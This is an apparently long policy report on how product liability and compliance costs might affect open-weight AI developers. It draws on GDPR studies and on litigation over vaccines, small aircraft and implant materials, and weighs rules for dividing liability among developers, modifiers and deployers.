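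However, total production costs rose by only 0.6% for software firms, 0.2% for services and 0.1% for manufacturers, because data is a small part of what most firms spend. These figures cover only costs that vary with output, so they leave out much of the fixed cost of compliance. They also leave out multinationals, which include the largest incumbents.

At least one study, *Data rule hanging over platform competition* (Yang 2025), finds that the GDPR reduced concentration in EU social media between 2015 and 2020, with a stronger effect on large companies. Part of that reduction came before the EU passed the law, so the result depends on companies having reacted to drafts of it. Still, a privacy law would plausibly hurt the companies that depend most on personal data. A liability rule could also hurt incumbents most if it targeted something that mainly they do, such as running chatbots for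 hundreds of millions of people.

In their 2026 literature review, *Innovation and the GDPR*, Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find modest effects at most but concluded that the GDPR has significantly harmed innovation in Europe, although several widely discussed papers have serious methodological flaws. Some of the better evidence points to a small effect. In German survey data up to 2020, total innovation didn't fall, but sales from entirely new products fell by 0.9% and sales from products new only to the firm rose by 1.8%. Smaller and younger firms were among those driving the shift.

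### Compliance work by size of firm

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated the burden of all American regulation, whereas the GDPR studies concern a single law. They used official data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. They scored 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then calculated the share of each firm's wage bill spent on regulatory tasks. The average was 1.34% on their strictest definition and 3.33% on a broad one that includes tax compliance.

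Spending to comply with American regulation, as a share of wages, is lowest at the smallest firms, rises until a firm has about 500 employees, and then declines. At that size, the share is 47% greater than at the smallest firms and 18% greater than at the largest. If the smallest firms spent 1% of wages on compliance, those with 500 employees would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to lawmakers exempting small firms from many rules, and the decline to large firms saving money by giving compliance work to specialists. They find no evidence that inspectors' leniency towards small firms has a sizeable effect.

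This doesn't support a liability rule that applies equally to everyone, because the small firms in the data benefit from exemptions that such a rule would lack. The measure also omits the one-time cost of learning the rules, payments to outside lawyers and consultants, and projects that firms abandon. A five-person AI developer would probably face all three. And since the data cover only existing firms, they don't measure how many people regulation discouraged from starting a firm.

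### Why large firms may gain

The studies point to several mechanisms, and each would call for a different change to a bill.

According to surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues, complying with the GDPR cost small and medium-sized businesses about $1.7 million and large ones about $70 million. The large firms paid about 41 times as much, so the cost wasn't purely fixed. But a firm with 1,000 times the revenue of a smaller one would still have spent a much smaller share of its revenue on compliance.

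Business customers may also move to suppliers they trust to comply. Under the GDPR, a website can be jointly responsible for a vendor's violation. Peukert and colleagues reason that a site unable to judge its vendors' risks will protect itself by using fewer of them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that big vendors may have offered better compliance or a better product. They rule out one popular explanation, that visitors were more willing to consent to familiar names, because concentration rose by a similar amount whether or not a site used a standard tool for consent notices.

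This mechanism could matter a great deal for AI. A hospital that might have to pay for a chatbot's mistakes will prefer a supplier with enough money to share the cost, which a volunteer who publishes weights can't offer. Closed developers could benefit, but so could a large cloud company that hosts an open-weight model and promises to cover its customers' losses. The weights would then stay in use, but more of the business would go to a few hosts.

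Legal uncertainty does the most harm early, before courts and regulators have clarified the rules. For years after the GDPR took effect in 2018, firms could not be sure how regulators would calculate fines or when a foreign website counted as targeting Europeans. One German developer told Janßen and colleagues about removing several small apps to minimise the risk, because the legal situation was unclear. Negligence liability creates the same problem, since nobody knows what reasonable care means for a model until courts have decided some cases. Incumbents have the money to comply cautiously in the meantime. The uncertainty should shrink as courts decide more cases, but small developers may have left by then.

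### Thresholds that discourage growth

Exempting small firms spares them the fixed costs of compliance, but it also gives them a reason to stay small. Many French labour rules begin to apply at 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many firms just below that threshold.

American securities law provides a cleaner test of both the cost and the threshold. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made listed companies assess their internal financial controls. Companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million could delay complying. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this cut-off to compare similar small companies that did and didn't have to comply. Those that complied reported their earnings more conservatively, as the law intended, but the costs were large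 enough to lower their market value overall. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies below the cut-off kept themselves small by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders.

These companies were already listed on a stock exchange, so they were larger than most open-weight start-ups. The studies also don't measure concentration, but they show that an exemption can protect small firms while reducing the number that grow into competitors for the incumbents. The effect of a threshold for AI would depend on what it counted. Headcount is a poor measure, because a team of twelve can publish a model that millions of people use.

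### What carries over to AI developers

The cost of computing already limits how many organisations can train a leading model. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes economies of scale and data advantages pushing AI towards concentration, while new firms continue to challenge the leaders. The effect to estimate is how much a liability rule would add to these pressures towards concentration.

The fixed compliance cost can be roughly compared with the cost of computing. Harvey trained Tenet for two months on about 150 chips, or roughly 216,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $1.1 million at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. The other two computing costs in the table are also assumptions, and all three exclude salaries.

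| | Cost of computing | A $5 million compliance cost adds | A $500,000 compliance cost adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model trained from scratch | $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Mid-sized open-weight model | $20 million | 25% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuned model like Tenet | $1.1 million | About 460% | About 46% |

A developer that can raise $1 billion for computing won't give up over another $5 million in compliance costs. Those costs alone are therefore unlikely to change how many companies build leading models, but they could affect who builds mid-sized ones, because a university or start-up may have only just enough money for the computing.

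The GDPR studies also can't show whether Alibaba or Google would stop publishing weights, because the main threat to these companies is expected damages from copies that others have downloaded. The GDPR created no comparable risk for Google, which could change its own products and collect revenue from them.

Modifiers are the closest match to the app developers because they are numerous, many earn little or nothing, and it is hard to predict which of their models will prove useful. If a rule applied to all of them, a large share of the more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen might disappear from Hugging Face, mostly unnoticed. As with apps, the greater loss would be the useful models that nobody made. The number of models would probably fall less than the number of apps did if the rule exempted non-commercial releases, as the EU's product liability rules do for open-source software.

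Small deployers are more like the websites. A clinic can choose among several chatbots, and a rule that made it liable for their mistakes would push it towards well-known suppliers. This shift could happen within weeks, since many businesses can switch models about as easily as websites dropped vendors.

In response to the GDPR, websites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as those whose visitors were mostly European. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because fines depend on global revenue, so a site with few European visitors risked as much as one with many and had less to gain from serving them. Developers who release weights worldwide might react similarly to a state whose liability rule ignored how much business they did there, for example by excluding that state in their licences.

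### What AI rules are expected to cost

Before the EU adopted its AI Act, the European Commission paid for a forecast of compliance costs. Renda and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, including many medical ones, to have such a system, which consists of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product.

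These forecasts are based on an early version of the law and don't show what companies have actually paid, but they can be used to check the $5 million in the earlier example. A medical start-up with €2 million in annual revenue would spend between 10% and 17% of a year's revenue setting up the system, then nearly 4% a year maintaining it. For a company with €2 billion in annual revenue, the set-up cost would be less than 0.02% of a year's revenue. A firm that already makes medical devices would pay less than a newcomer, because medical device law requires a similar system.

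The burden on the start-up is heavy, but the company could probably survive it if investors expect the business to grow. A volunteer who offers the same fine-tuned model for free has no revenue to cover it. If a liability rule led courts to expect a system like this from everyone who releases a modified model, many of the smallest modifiers would have to stop, even if they had never harmed anyone.

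## Testing the estimate against industries changed by lawsuits

Every business pays in advance to comply with a rule such as the GDPR, whereas liability costs nothing until somebody sues and can then cost far more than the product ever earned. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, American makers of childhood vaccines, small aircraft and raw materials for medical implants faced claims that were large compared with their sales. Many stopped selling, and Congress eventually passed a law to protect each group.

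Other changes affected the vaccine and aircraft industries at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the damage lawsuits caused. The implant evidence has less of this problem, and the companies that withdrew in that case were also the most similar to an open-weight developer.

### Childhood vaccines

The DTP vaccine protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). In the early 1980s many American parents came to believe its pertussis component had injured their children's brains. Lawsuits against three manufacturers rose from 4 in 1980 to 73 in 1984, and the average claim grew from $10.8 million to $46.5 million, according to *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023). Manufacturers also had trouble predicting what courts would do. Injury law is state law, so a company selling nationwide potentially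 faced 51 sets of rules, according to the National Academies' *Liability for the Production and Sale of Vaccines* (1985).

By 1986 only two companies still made DTP. One made polio vaccine, and one made the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella.

Manning (1994), in *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines*, estimated how much of the price of the DTP vaccine came from liability by comparing it with DT, a vaccine that leaves out pertussis. The pertussis component costs almost nothing to add but had attracted numerous lawsuits, so Manning used changes in the gap between the two prices to measure the cost of liability. By this measure, liability made up as much as 90% of the price of DTP, according to *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009). The method may overstate the figure, because the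 few remaining DTP makers could also have raised prices because they faced little competition.

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, and it took full effect in 1988. The family of an injured child must apply to a federal fund before suing, and the fund pays without requiring proof that the manufacturer was careless. Families can't sue manufacturers over unavoidable side effects, though they can still sue over carelessness such as contaminating a batch. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Act also bars claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

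A tax on each dose pays for the fund. From 1988 to 1992 it was $4.56 for DTP and $0.06 for DT, which fits Manning's view that pertussis accounted for most of the cost. Buyers saw no saving at first. Lederle, one of the two remaining DTP makers, halved its lawsuit surcharge to $2.62 a dose in January 1988, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. But with the new tax, the combined charge rose from $5.24 to $7.18. Lederle's president told a Senate hearing that the price would stay the same until lawsuits declined.

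DTP prices did fall in the 1990s, according to the *Report on the United States Vaccine Industry*. Philipson and colleagues also found that prices fell after the law took effect, with no sign that vaccines became less safe. Kim and colleagues compared four vaccines that the law covered with others it didn't. They found that output of each covered vaccine rose by about 4 million doses a year relative to the others, but they found no clear effect on prices or the number of clinical trials.

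Kim and colleagues found a much larger response when Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, began paying for hepatitis B and flu vaccines. Output of each vaccine rose by as much as 20 million doses a year, and manufacturers ran about three more trials. Having a reliable buyer apparently did more to attract new products than being protected from lawsuits.

Few of the manufacturers that had left returned. Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, count 26 licensed manufacturers in 1967 and 12 in 2002. They attribute much of the decline to fixed costs and competition. Developing a vaccine and building an approved factory costs a great deal, while an extra dose costs little, so rival manufacturers cut prices until most of them leave the market. Exits became more common after the mid-1960s, but stricter safety rules, stricter product liability and growing government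 purchases came at about the same time, so Danzon and Pereira can't separate their effects. The 2002 count also doesn't show that the 1986 law failed, since there might have been even fewer manufacturers without it.

Open-weight models have a similar cost structure, because training is expensive and copying is nearly free. If a developer leaves for fear of lawsuits, rivals may have taken its users by the time a legislature offers protection, in which case the protection would mostly help the developers that stayed.

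The reassuring result on vaccine safety is harder to apply to AI because no American agency has to approve a model before its release. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires clinical trials before a manufacturer can sell a vaccine. Philipson and colleagues argue that when a regulator already enforces a strict enough standard, liability raises the price without making the product safer. In their analysis, the same cut in liability can leave the public worse off if there is no such regulator. A compensation fund for AI would also need a different source of money, because free downloads have no price to tax.

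### Small aircraft

American manufacturers' deliveries of general aviation aircraft, which include private planes, trainers and business jets, fell from about 17,800 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Deliveries of small propeller planes fell most. Cessna stopped making them in 1986 and blamed the cost of product liability. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986.

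An aircraft can fly for decades, so manufacturers faced claims over tens of thousands of planes they had sold long before and others had since maintained, repaired and altered. Developers of open-weight models are in much the same position with downloaded copies.

These old aircraft exposed established manufacturers to claims that a newcomer didn't face. Alibaba has comparable exposure from billions of Qwen downloads, whereas a start-up publishing its first model has none. Liability for past releases can therefore weaken incumbents, but it doesn't by itself give them a reason to stop, because stopping production doesn't cancel claims over aircraft already in service. A manufacturer deciding whether to build another plane would consider the claims that plane might bring and whether the old claims were about to bankrupt the company anyway.

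Lawsuits probably don't explain the whole fall in plane production. Deliveries dropped by about three quarters between 1978 and 1982, when the United States went through two recessions and very high interest rates. Fuel had also become expensive, and manufacturers had sold so many long-lasting planes in the 1970s that buyers could find a good used one for much less than a new one. *A Policy Investigation of Product Liability in the U.S. General Aviation Manufacturing* (1993) acknowledges that several factors may have contributed, but notes claims that liability was the most important. Nelson and Drews attribute a 90% fall in sales to liability, which seems too much given the other pressures.

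The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most suits against manufacturers over aircraft and parts more than 18 years old. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that don't fly scheduled passenger services, and it protects manufacturers even if they were negligent. The act still allows suits by people who were not aboard, such as someone hit by a falling plane, and by anyone injured because the manufacturer hid a defect from the aviation regulator.

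Cessna had promised to build propeller planes again if Congress changed the law, and it restarted production in 1996. A strong economy helped industry deliveries reach about 2,800 in 2000. Deliveries remained well below 1970s levels, and average prices kept rising, according to an encyclopedia article on the *General Aviation Revitalization Act*.

The law's effect on safety is easier to isolate. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year limit as a natural experiment. Manufacturers had built the planes many years earlier and could no longer alter them, so any change in accidents had to come from owners and pilots. The end of manufacturers' liability was associated with a drop of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*. Owners and pilots apparently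 took more care once they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay.

Nelson and Drews found that liability had also made flying more dangerous by ageing the fleet. New planes became scarce and expensive, so people kept flying old ones, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some people built their own planes, which have more accidents. If developers stopped publishing new weights, businesses might keep using old models with known faults or turn to amateur modifications of them.

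Helland and Tabarrok's result supports protecting a developer from claims by a company that runs its model, since that company can test and monitor the model in use. It is much weaker evidence about injuries to other people, because the 1994 law did not limit claims by people outside the aircraft. A pilot who loses the right to sue still has every reason to avoid a crash, but the arthritis patient given the wrong methotrexate schedule had no way to make the chatbot safer.

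The 18-year limit also allowed time for defects to show up over thousands of flights. A model may be out of date within a year, so an 18-year limit would protect hardly anyone who released one, but a limit of a few months might expire before anyone discovered a serious fault.

### Suppliers sued over implants they didn't make

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw-joint implants. The FDA approved its product in 1983, and surgeons liked it, but several years later the implants began to break up and damage the surrounding bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants.

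*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes the lawsuits DuPont faced over implants made with a material it supplied. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from these sales. It faced 651 lawsuits, involving 1,605 patients and their spouses, in more than 40 states. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit.

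Nearly all of this loss was defence costs (nD in the cost formula) rather than damages. The law favoured DuPont, since its material was sound and Vitek had designed the implant.

DuPont and other suppliers had sold to implant makers for about 30 years. They usually warned customers that the material wasn't made for medical use, and that the customer had to judge whether it was safe. Open-weight developers do much the same when they put a disclaimer on a download page. The warnings may have helped DuPont win, but they didn't stop people from suing.

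Patients also sued silicone suppliers over breast implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993 DuPont told its customers that it would do the same within about a year, citing "unpredictable and excessive costs of doing business". It would still sell material for temporary implants, but only under contracts that dealt with the risk, and its policy on other medical devices didn't change. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as the main reason. Many of the others demanded that customers promise to cover the supplier's losses and prove they had enough insurance or assets to do so.

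The withdrawal cost suppliers very little, because implant makers bought $1 of polymers for every $20,000 the suppliers earned from other industries (0.005%).

Galasso and Luo explain the decision with a simple model. A supplier sells the same material to a small risky market and a large safe one. It can charge a different price in each, and an extra unit costs nothing to make. In the risky market, the share of possible customers who buy is 1 − p, where p is the price on a scale from 0 to 1. Each unit sold there also brings an expected liability cost of l, so the supplier's profit in that market is

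(p − l)(1 − p)

The supplier's profit is largest when its price p is (1 + l)/2, where l is the liability cost per customer. Without liability, the supplier charges 0.5 and half the possible customers buy. If l is 0.4, it charges 0.7 and only 30% buy. Once l reaches 1, no customer will pay enough to cover the cost, so the supplier leaves the risky market and keeps selling in the safe one. Galasso and Luo let l include legal fees, lost time and a dislike of uncertainty as well as expected damages, so a supplier that expects to win every case may still withdraw.

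### The fall in implant patents

To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo examined 46,645 American medical device patents filed from 1985 to 1995. They sorted the patents into 2,696 narrow fields and counted a field as an implant field if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants. They then compared implant fields with the rest before and after Vitek's bankruptcy, leaving out jaw and breast implants, where the products themselves had failed.

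If implant fields had kept pace with other devices, they would have had 1.54 patents a year. They had about 0.56 fewer, a shortfall of 36%. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew. By 1995 it was about four times as large as in 1990.

Galasso and Luo tested whether patients had lost confidence in implants generally, or whether implant makers had feared lawsuits against themselves. Hospital records show no significant drop in operations involving implants. Patenting by American firms also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which sold in the same American market but could buy polymers more easily from suppliers outside the United States. Both results suggest that the shortage of materials was a major cause, though Galasso and Luo don't claim it was the only one.

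Some firms could have moved their research from implants to other devices, which would exaggerate the loss, but such shifts account for at most 17% of the effect. Applications to the FDA for new high-risk implants also fell, by about half in Galasso and Luo's preferred estimate.

Patenting fell more among larger inventors, except the six largest firms. Relative to each group's average, it fell by about 21% among inventors with one to four patents, 30% among those with five to 40, and 38% among those with more than 40, but only 18% among the six largest firms. Those firms probably had the money to offer suppliers insurance and guarantees, and may have found it easier to buy abroad. If open-weight developers withdrew, the largest modifiers and deployers might similarly negotiate private access to weights, while large companies just below them in size could not.

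The decline included valuable ideas as well as weak ones, since the number of patents in the fifth that later inventors cited most fell by about 24%. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but this rough figure doesn't fully count any injuries avoided because fewer new implants reached patients.

Neither DuPont nor other companies patented fewer of the affected polymers, because sales to other industries still justified the research. Someone who studied only the companies in court would have found no harm to innovation. A study of open-weight liability that counted only new models from large developers could miss the harm in the same way, because those developers could keep training models and sell access to them through an API.

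### The 1998 law protecting suppliers

Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in August 1998. It protects suppliers of raw materials and components for implants as long as they take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant, and the material isn't dangerous or defective. Suppliers can ask the court to dismiss them from a case early.

Early dismissal was probably the Act's most useful feature. Suppliers already had a good defence under ordinary law, but DuPont had spent ten years and $40 million proving it. In the Act's first 18 years, suppliers relied on the Act in five cases and won them all.

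Patenting of implants by American firms began to recover soon after 1998 and caught up with other devices within four or five years. It didn't rise above its old relative level, so inventors apparently hadn't saved up their ideas. Galasso and Luo call this evidence illustrative, because implant makers had also been looking for other materials and offering suppliers better guarantees. The recovery is still encouraging if a similar law is considered for open weights, but the Act came eight years after the lawsuits, and a delay that long would cover many generations of AI models.

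### Where an open-weight developer differs from DuPont

Galasso and Luo expect the same problem wherever large suppliers serve many industries, many of their customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and nobody can predict the harm well enough to write a good contract. They name AI as a likely example. An open-weight developer such as Alibaba fits this description. It earns little or nothing from a medical chatbot that another company builds on its model, but if the chatbot harms someone and that company has failed, Alibaba is the obvious company to sue.

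Unlike DuPont, the developer has no sale price to raise, and it can't stop supplying just one industry. Suppose a developer's weights have 1,000 kinds of use, each of which brings it $1,000 a year in cloud business, and medical use carries an expected liability of $300,000 a year. DuPont would have dropped the medical customers and kept the rest. The developer can forbid medical use in its licence, but it can't enforce this on private computers, so it weighs the whole $1 million against the $300,000 and keeps publishing. If the expected liability rises to $2 million, it stops publishing for everybody, including people who use the model for spreadsheets. An open-weight developer may therefore tolerate more risk from a single use than DuPont did, but its withdrawal would do wider damage.

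That damage would take longer to appear because a downloaded model never runs out, while implant makers who stockpiled polymers eventually had to find more. Modifiers could keep using the last published version until it fell too far behind newer closed models. They could also switch to other developers, an option American implant makers often lacked. American businesses already build on Chinese weights, for example.

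The comparison between DuPont and a model developer is weakest on fault. DuPont's polymer was a standard material that became harmful when it was put into a jaw. A model can already make the injurious mistake before anyone fine-tunes it, as when the original and fine-tuned versions both recommend methotrexate every day. The developer could have found that mistake by testing, and protecting developers from all claims would remove a reason to test. The 1998 Act avoids this problem by excluding defective materials from its protection. A court can usually check whether a polymer matches what the customer ordered, but a general-purpose model has no comparable specification for how often it may be wrong about drug doses.

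DuPont withdrew after hundreds of people had sued it. Developers of open weights have so far faced no comparable number of lawsuits over other companies' products, so we can't infer from the implant case how they would respond to a new statute before anyone sued under it. But news coverage of DuPont's cases frightened suppliers that nobody had sued, which suggests that one expensive case against a well-known developer could affect many other developers.

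### When liability encourages innovation

Lawsuits against makers of finished products have had a milder effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a large group of lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new product of that type. Competitors making the same type of device also slowed down, but by less.

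The slowdown didn't spread to other types of device, and it ended soon after the lawsuits did. Devices that firms introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones. A device maker can respond to a lawsuit by redesigning the device, while DuPont could do little except stop selling.

These results are more relevant to a large company running a chatbot than to a start-up. All 45 firms were leaders in their industry, so the study doesn't show how many companies like Vitek would survive. The lawsuits also lasted about seven years on average, and a company that held back new medical chatbots for that long would probably lose the market.

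In a 1993 study of large American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15% at average levels of liability cost, but lowered it at very high levels. Firms facing moderate liability can gain by developing safer products, but very large costs leave too little profit to justify new ones. The study compared firms in the 1980s and didn't follow a change in the law, so part of the pattern may arise because inventive firms make products that are riskier to insure.

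Evidence from doctors supports the same conclusion. Galasso and Luo's implant study summarises earlier work finding that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. In an article for the Cato Institute, the two economists explain that doctors who worry about lawsuits buy technology that lowers the risk of injury, so reducing that worry shrinks the market for it.

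A hospital that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes will likewise pay more for a well-tested model. An open-weight developer would have to share that money with every host that runs the same weights, so moderate liability will probably encourage safety research less among developers that give models away than among those that don't.

### What each case predicts for open weights

The implant case supports the earlier estimate that large open-weight developers have the strongest reason to stop publishing, and it suggests that legal defence costs alone could make them stop. The other cases are more useful for predicting how users would behave and whether the supply of open-weight models would recover.

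| Case | Prediction for open weights | Strength of the likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccines | Heavy liability drives some developers out, and later protection helps those that stayed more than it brings others back | Weak to moderate: both products are costly to develop and cheap to copy, but vaccine makers charge for each dose and a regulator checks safety first |
| Small aircraft | Ending liability for old releases makes the companies that run them more careful and restores only part of the supply | Moderate for claims by those companies, weak for injuries to other people |
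| Implant materials | After a wave of lawsuits, large developers stop publishing weights even if they win in court, and most modifiers lose | Strong on the developer's incentives, weaker on fault and on the lack of other suppliers |
| Lawsuits against device makers | Companies that sell chatbots delay new products in the affected field and later offer safer ones | Strong for large deployers and closed developers, weak for those that only publish weights |
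| Viscusi and Moore's manufacturers | Moderate liability increases safety research, and very high liability reduces it | Moderate for developers that charge for access, weak for those that don't |

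## Choosing who pays among developers, modifiers, hosts and deployers

DuPont faced hundreds of lawsuits largely because Vitek, which had designed the implants, was bankrupt. A legislature that wants to protect AI developers from similar lawsuits can decide in advance which company in the supply chain should pay.

The best-known principle for that decision comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If everyone could bargain freely, the law's choice would matter less, because the people at risk could pay the cheapest avoider to take care. But the arthritis patient and the developer can't bargain, because the patient has never heard of the developer and the developer doesn't know who has downloaded its weights.

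### Finding the cheapest cost avoider

The developer is probably the cheapest avoider of mistakes that matter in many uses, but a deployer can more cheaply avoid those that matter only in its own. Suppose 200 medical start-ups build on the same open weights, and a test for dosing errors costs $50,000. The developer can run the test once, while the start-ups would spend $10 million running it separately. But the same weights may have 1,000 other kinds of use. Running a similar test for each would cost the developer $50 million, while each deployer needs only the test for its own use. Fine-tuning can also introduce new errors, so the start-ups have to test their own versions even if the developer has tested the original weights.

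When nobody can tell who could prevent a harm at the lowest cost, Calabresi suggested placing liability on the party that can most easily get others to act. A hospital comparing ten models can ask for test results and reject any model without them. An open-weight developer has no such influence over a stranger who downloads its model.

The founder of Drupal, a free program for running websites, makes a similar argument in *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es. He would hold developers responsible for testing and the decision to release, sites such as Hugging Face for a file's origin and integrity, product builders for what a system can access, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to drink-driving, where many American states punish the driver and also let the victim sue a bar that served a visibly drunk customer.

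Control is an imperfect guide to who can prevent harm without sacrificing much else, though. A developer always controls whether to publish a model's weights. Keeping them private would prevent every injury from downloaded copies, but it would also prevent every other use of those copies.

Legislators could instead choose whoever is best able to pay, benefits from the activity, or is easiest for the victim to sue. These principles often conflict. Martin Ebers, a law professor, appeals to both the "least-cost avoider" and the "superior insurer" in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*, which criticises the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025. He objects that the bill put every duty on developers, and that this would be especially hard on open-source developers, who have little contact with users. But his two principles can point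 to different companies. A twelve-person start-up may be the least-cost avoider of a dosing error while Alibaba is a much better insurer.

### Who would pay for four kinds of harm

| Harm | Cheapest avoider | Best able to pay | Benefits most | Easiest to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A background-check service invents a conviction | The service, which can check court records | Often the developer | The service | The service |
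| An unmodified model gives a clinic's patient a dangerous dose | The developer for common errors, the clinic for unusual ones | A large developer or host | The clinic and the host | The clinic |
| A criminal uses a model after someone has removed its safeguards | The criminal and the modifier | The developer | The criminal | The developer |
| An airline lets a chatbot misstate its refund policy | The airline | The airline | The airline | The airline |

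The airline in the last row is Air Canada. Its chatbot told a passenger that he could pay full price and claim a bereavement discount later, as MultiState recounts in *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. Only the airline could easily have checked the chatbot's answer against its policy.

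The principles conflict most when someone has removed the safeguards. Suppose an anonymous modifier strips out a model's refusals and a criminal uses the result to defraud a pensioner. She can't find either of them, so her lawyer will pursue the developer, just as Vitek's patients pursued DuPont. LawAI, a legal research institute, has warned senators that existing law may penalise the wrong actors and do too little to deter criminal misuse.

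Making the developer pay is reasonable only if it skipped a precaution that would still have worked after the modification, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. If no such precaution existed, holding the developer liable would discourage publication without making published models safer.

### Five ways to divide an award

Suppose a court awards the arthritis patient $10 million and finds the developer 10% at fault, the start-up that fine-tuned the model 70% and the clinic 20%. The start-up has only $1 million.

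If each party pays according to its fault, the developer pays $1 million, the clinic pays $2 million and the start-up pays the $1 million it has. The patient receives $4 million.

Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect the full $10 million from the start-up, the clinic or the developer. If the clinic and the developer divide the start-up's shortfall in proportion to their fault, the clinic pays $6 million and the developer $3 million. If the clinic has only $2 million, the developer pays $7 million, though it bears only 10% of the fault. In Texas and some other states, a defendant must cover others' shares only if its own fault exceeds 50%, which would protect the developer here.

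A legislature could instead make the clinic pay first and let it recover money from the developer afterwards. This is simple for the patient, who already knows the clinic, but the clinic then has to find the developer, which may be unable to pay.

The other two rules determine whether the developer is liable at all. One makes the developer liable for any misuse it could have foreseen, and the other ends its liability once someone has substantially modified the model.

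| Rule | What an open-weight developer would have to do | Whether it can |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for foreseeable misuse | Predict misuse, test altered copies and remove dangerous abilities before release | Partly, because it can't stop misuse after release |
| Deployer pays, then recovers from the developer | Keep test records and enough money or insurance to repay deployers | Large companies can, most volunteers and start-ups can't |
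| Each pays according to fault | Record the care it took and keep every released version for experts to test | Yes, at modest cost |
| Joint and several liability | Make sure that modifiers and deployers are careful and can pay | No, unless it stops releasing weights to the public |
| Cut-off after substantial modification | State what the original is for and keep a copy for comparison | Yes, if the law defines the cut-off clearly |

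Making each party pay according to its fault suits open weights best, but it leaves this patient $6 million short. A legislature could reduce the shortfall by requiring companies that sell medical chatbots to carry insurance. An insurer can inspect a start-up's product, and the start-up can include the premium in its price.

A cut-off also protects open-weight developers, but it gives them less reason to make safeguards hard to remove. A developer might arrange for a friendly company to alter its model slightly and release that version.

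### SB 1047 and modified models

California's legislators tried to define such a cut-off in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and others of similar ability. Developers would have needed a way to shut these models down, protection against unauthorised modification, and a plan to prevent disasters such as a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. An open-weight developer can't shut down a downloaded copy. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, accepted that the bill might substantially inhibit open-source development, but thought this was justified for models that could cause enormous damage in the wrong hands.

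Wiener then announced that the original developer would not be liable for a copy that someone had fine-tuned with more than 25% of the original training computation. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) shows why this would rarely protect developers. Dolphin, a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen 2, gave completely different answers about Taiwan and Xinjiang, yet the fine-tuning took about 0.03% as long as the original training. Under the 25% rule, Alibaba would have remained responsible for the new behaviour if SB 1047 had covered Qwen 2. The model used only about 3% of the computation needed for coverage, but larger models are just as easy to alter.

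Howard proposed regulating deployment, meaning the running of a system, but not the release of weights. This would work for the clinic's chatbot. It would do little about a criminal who runs a modified model in private, because that person is already willing to break the law and the developer's last chance to act was before release.

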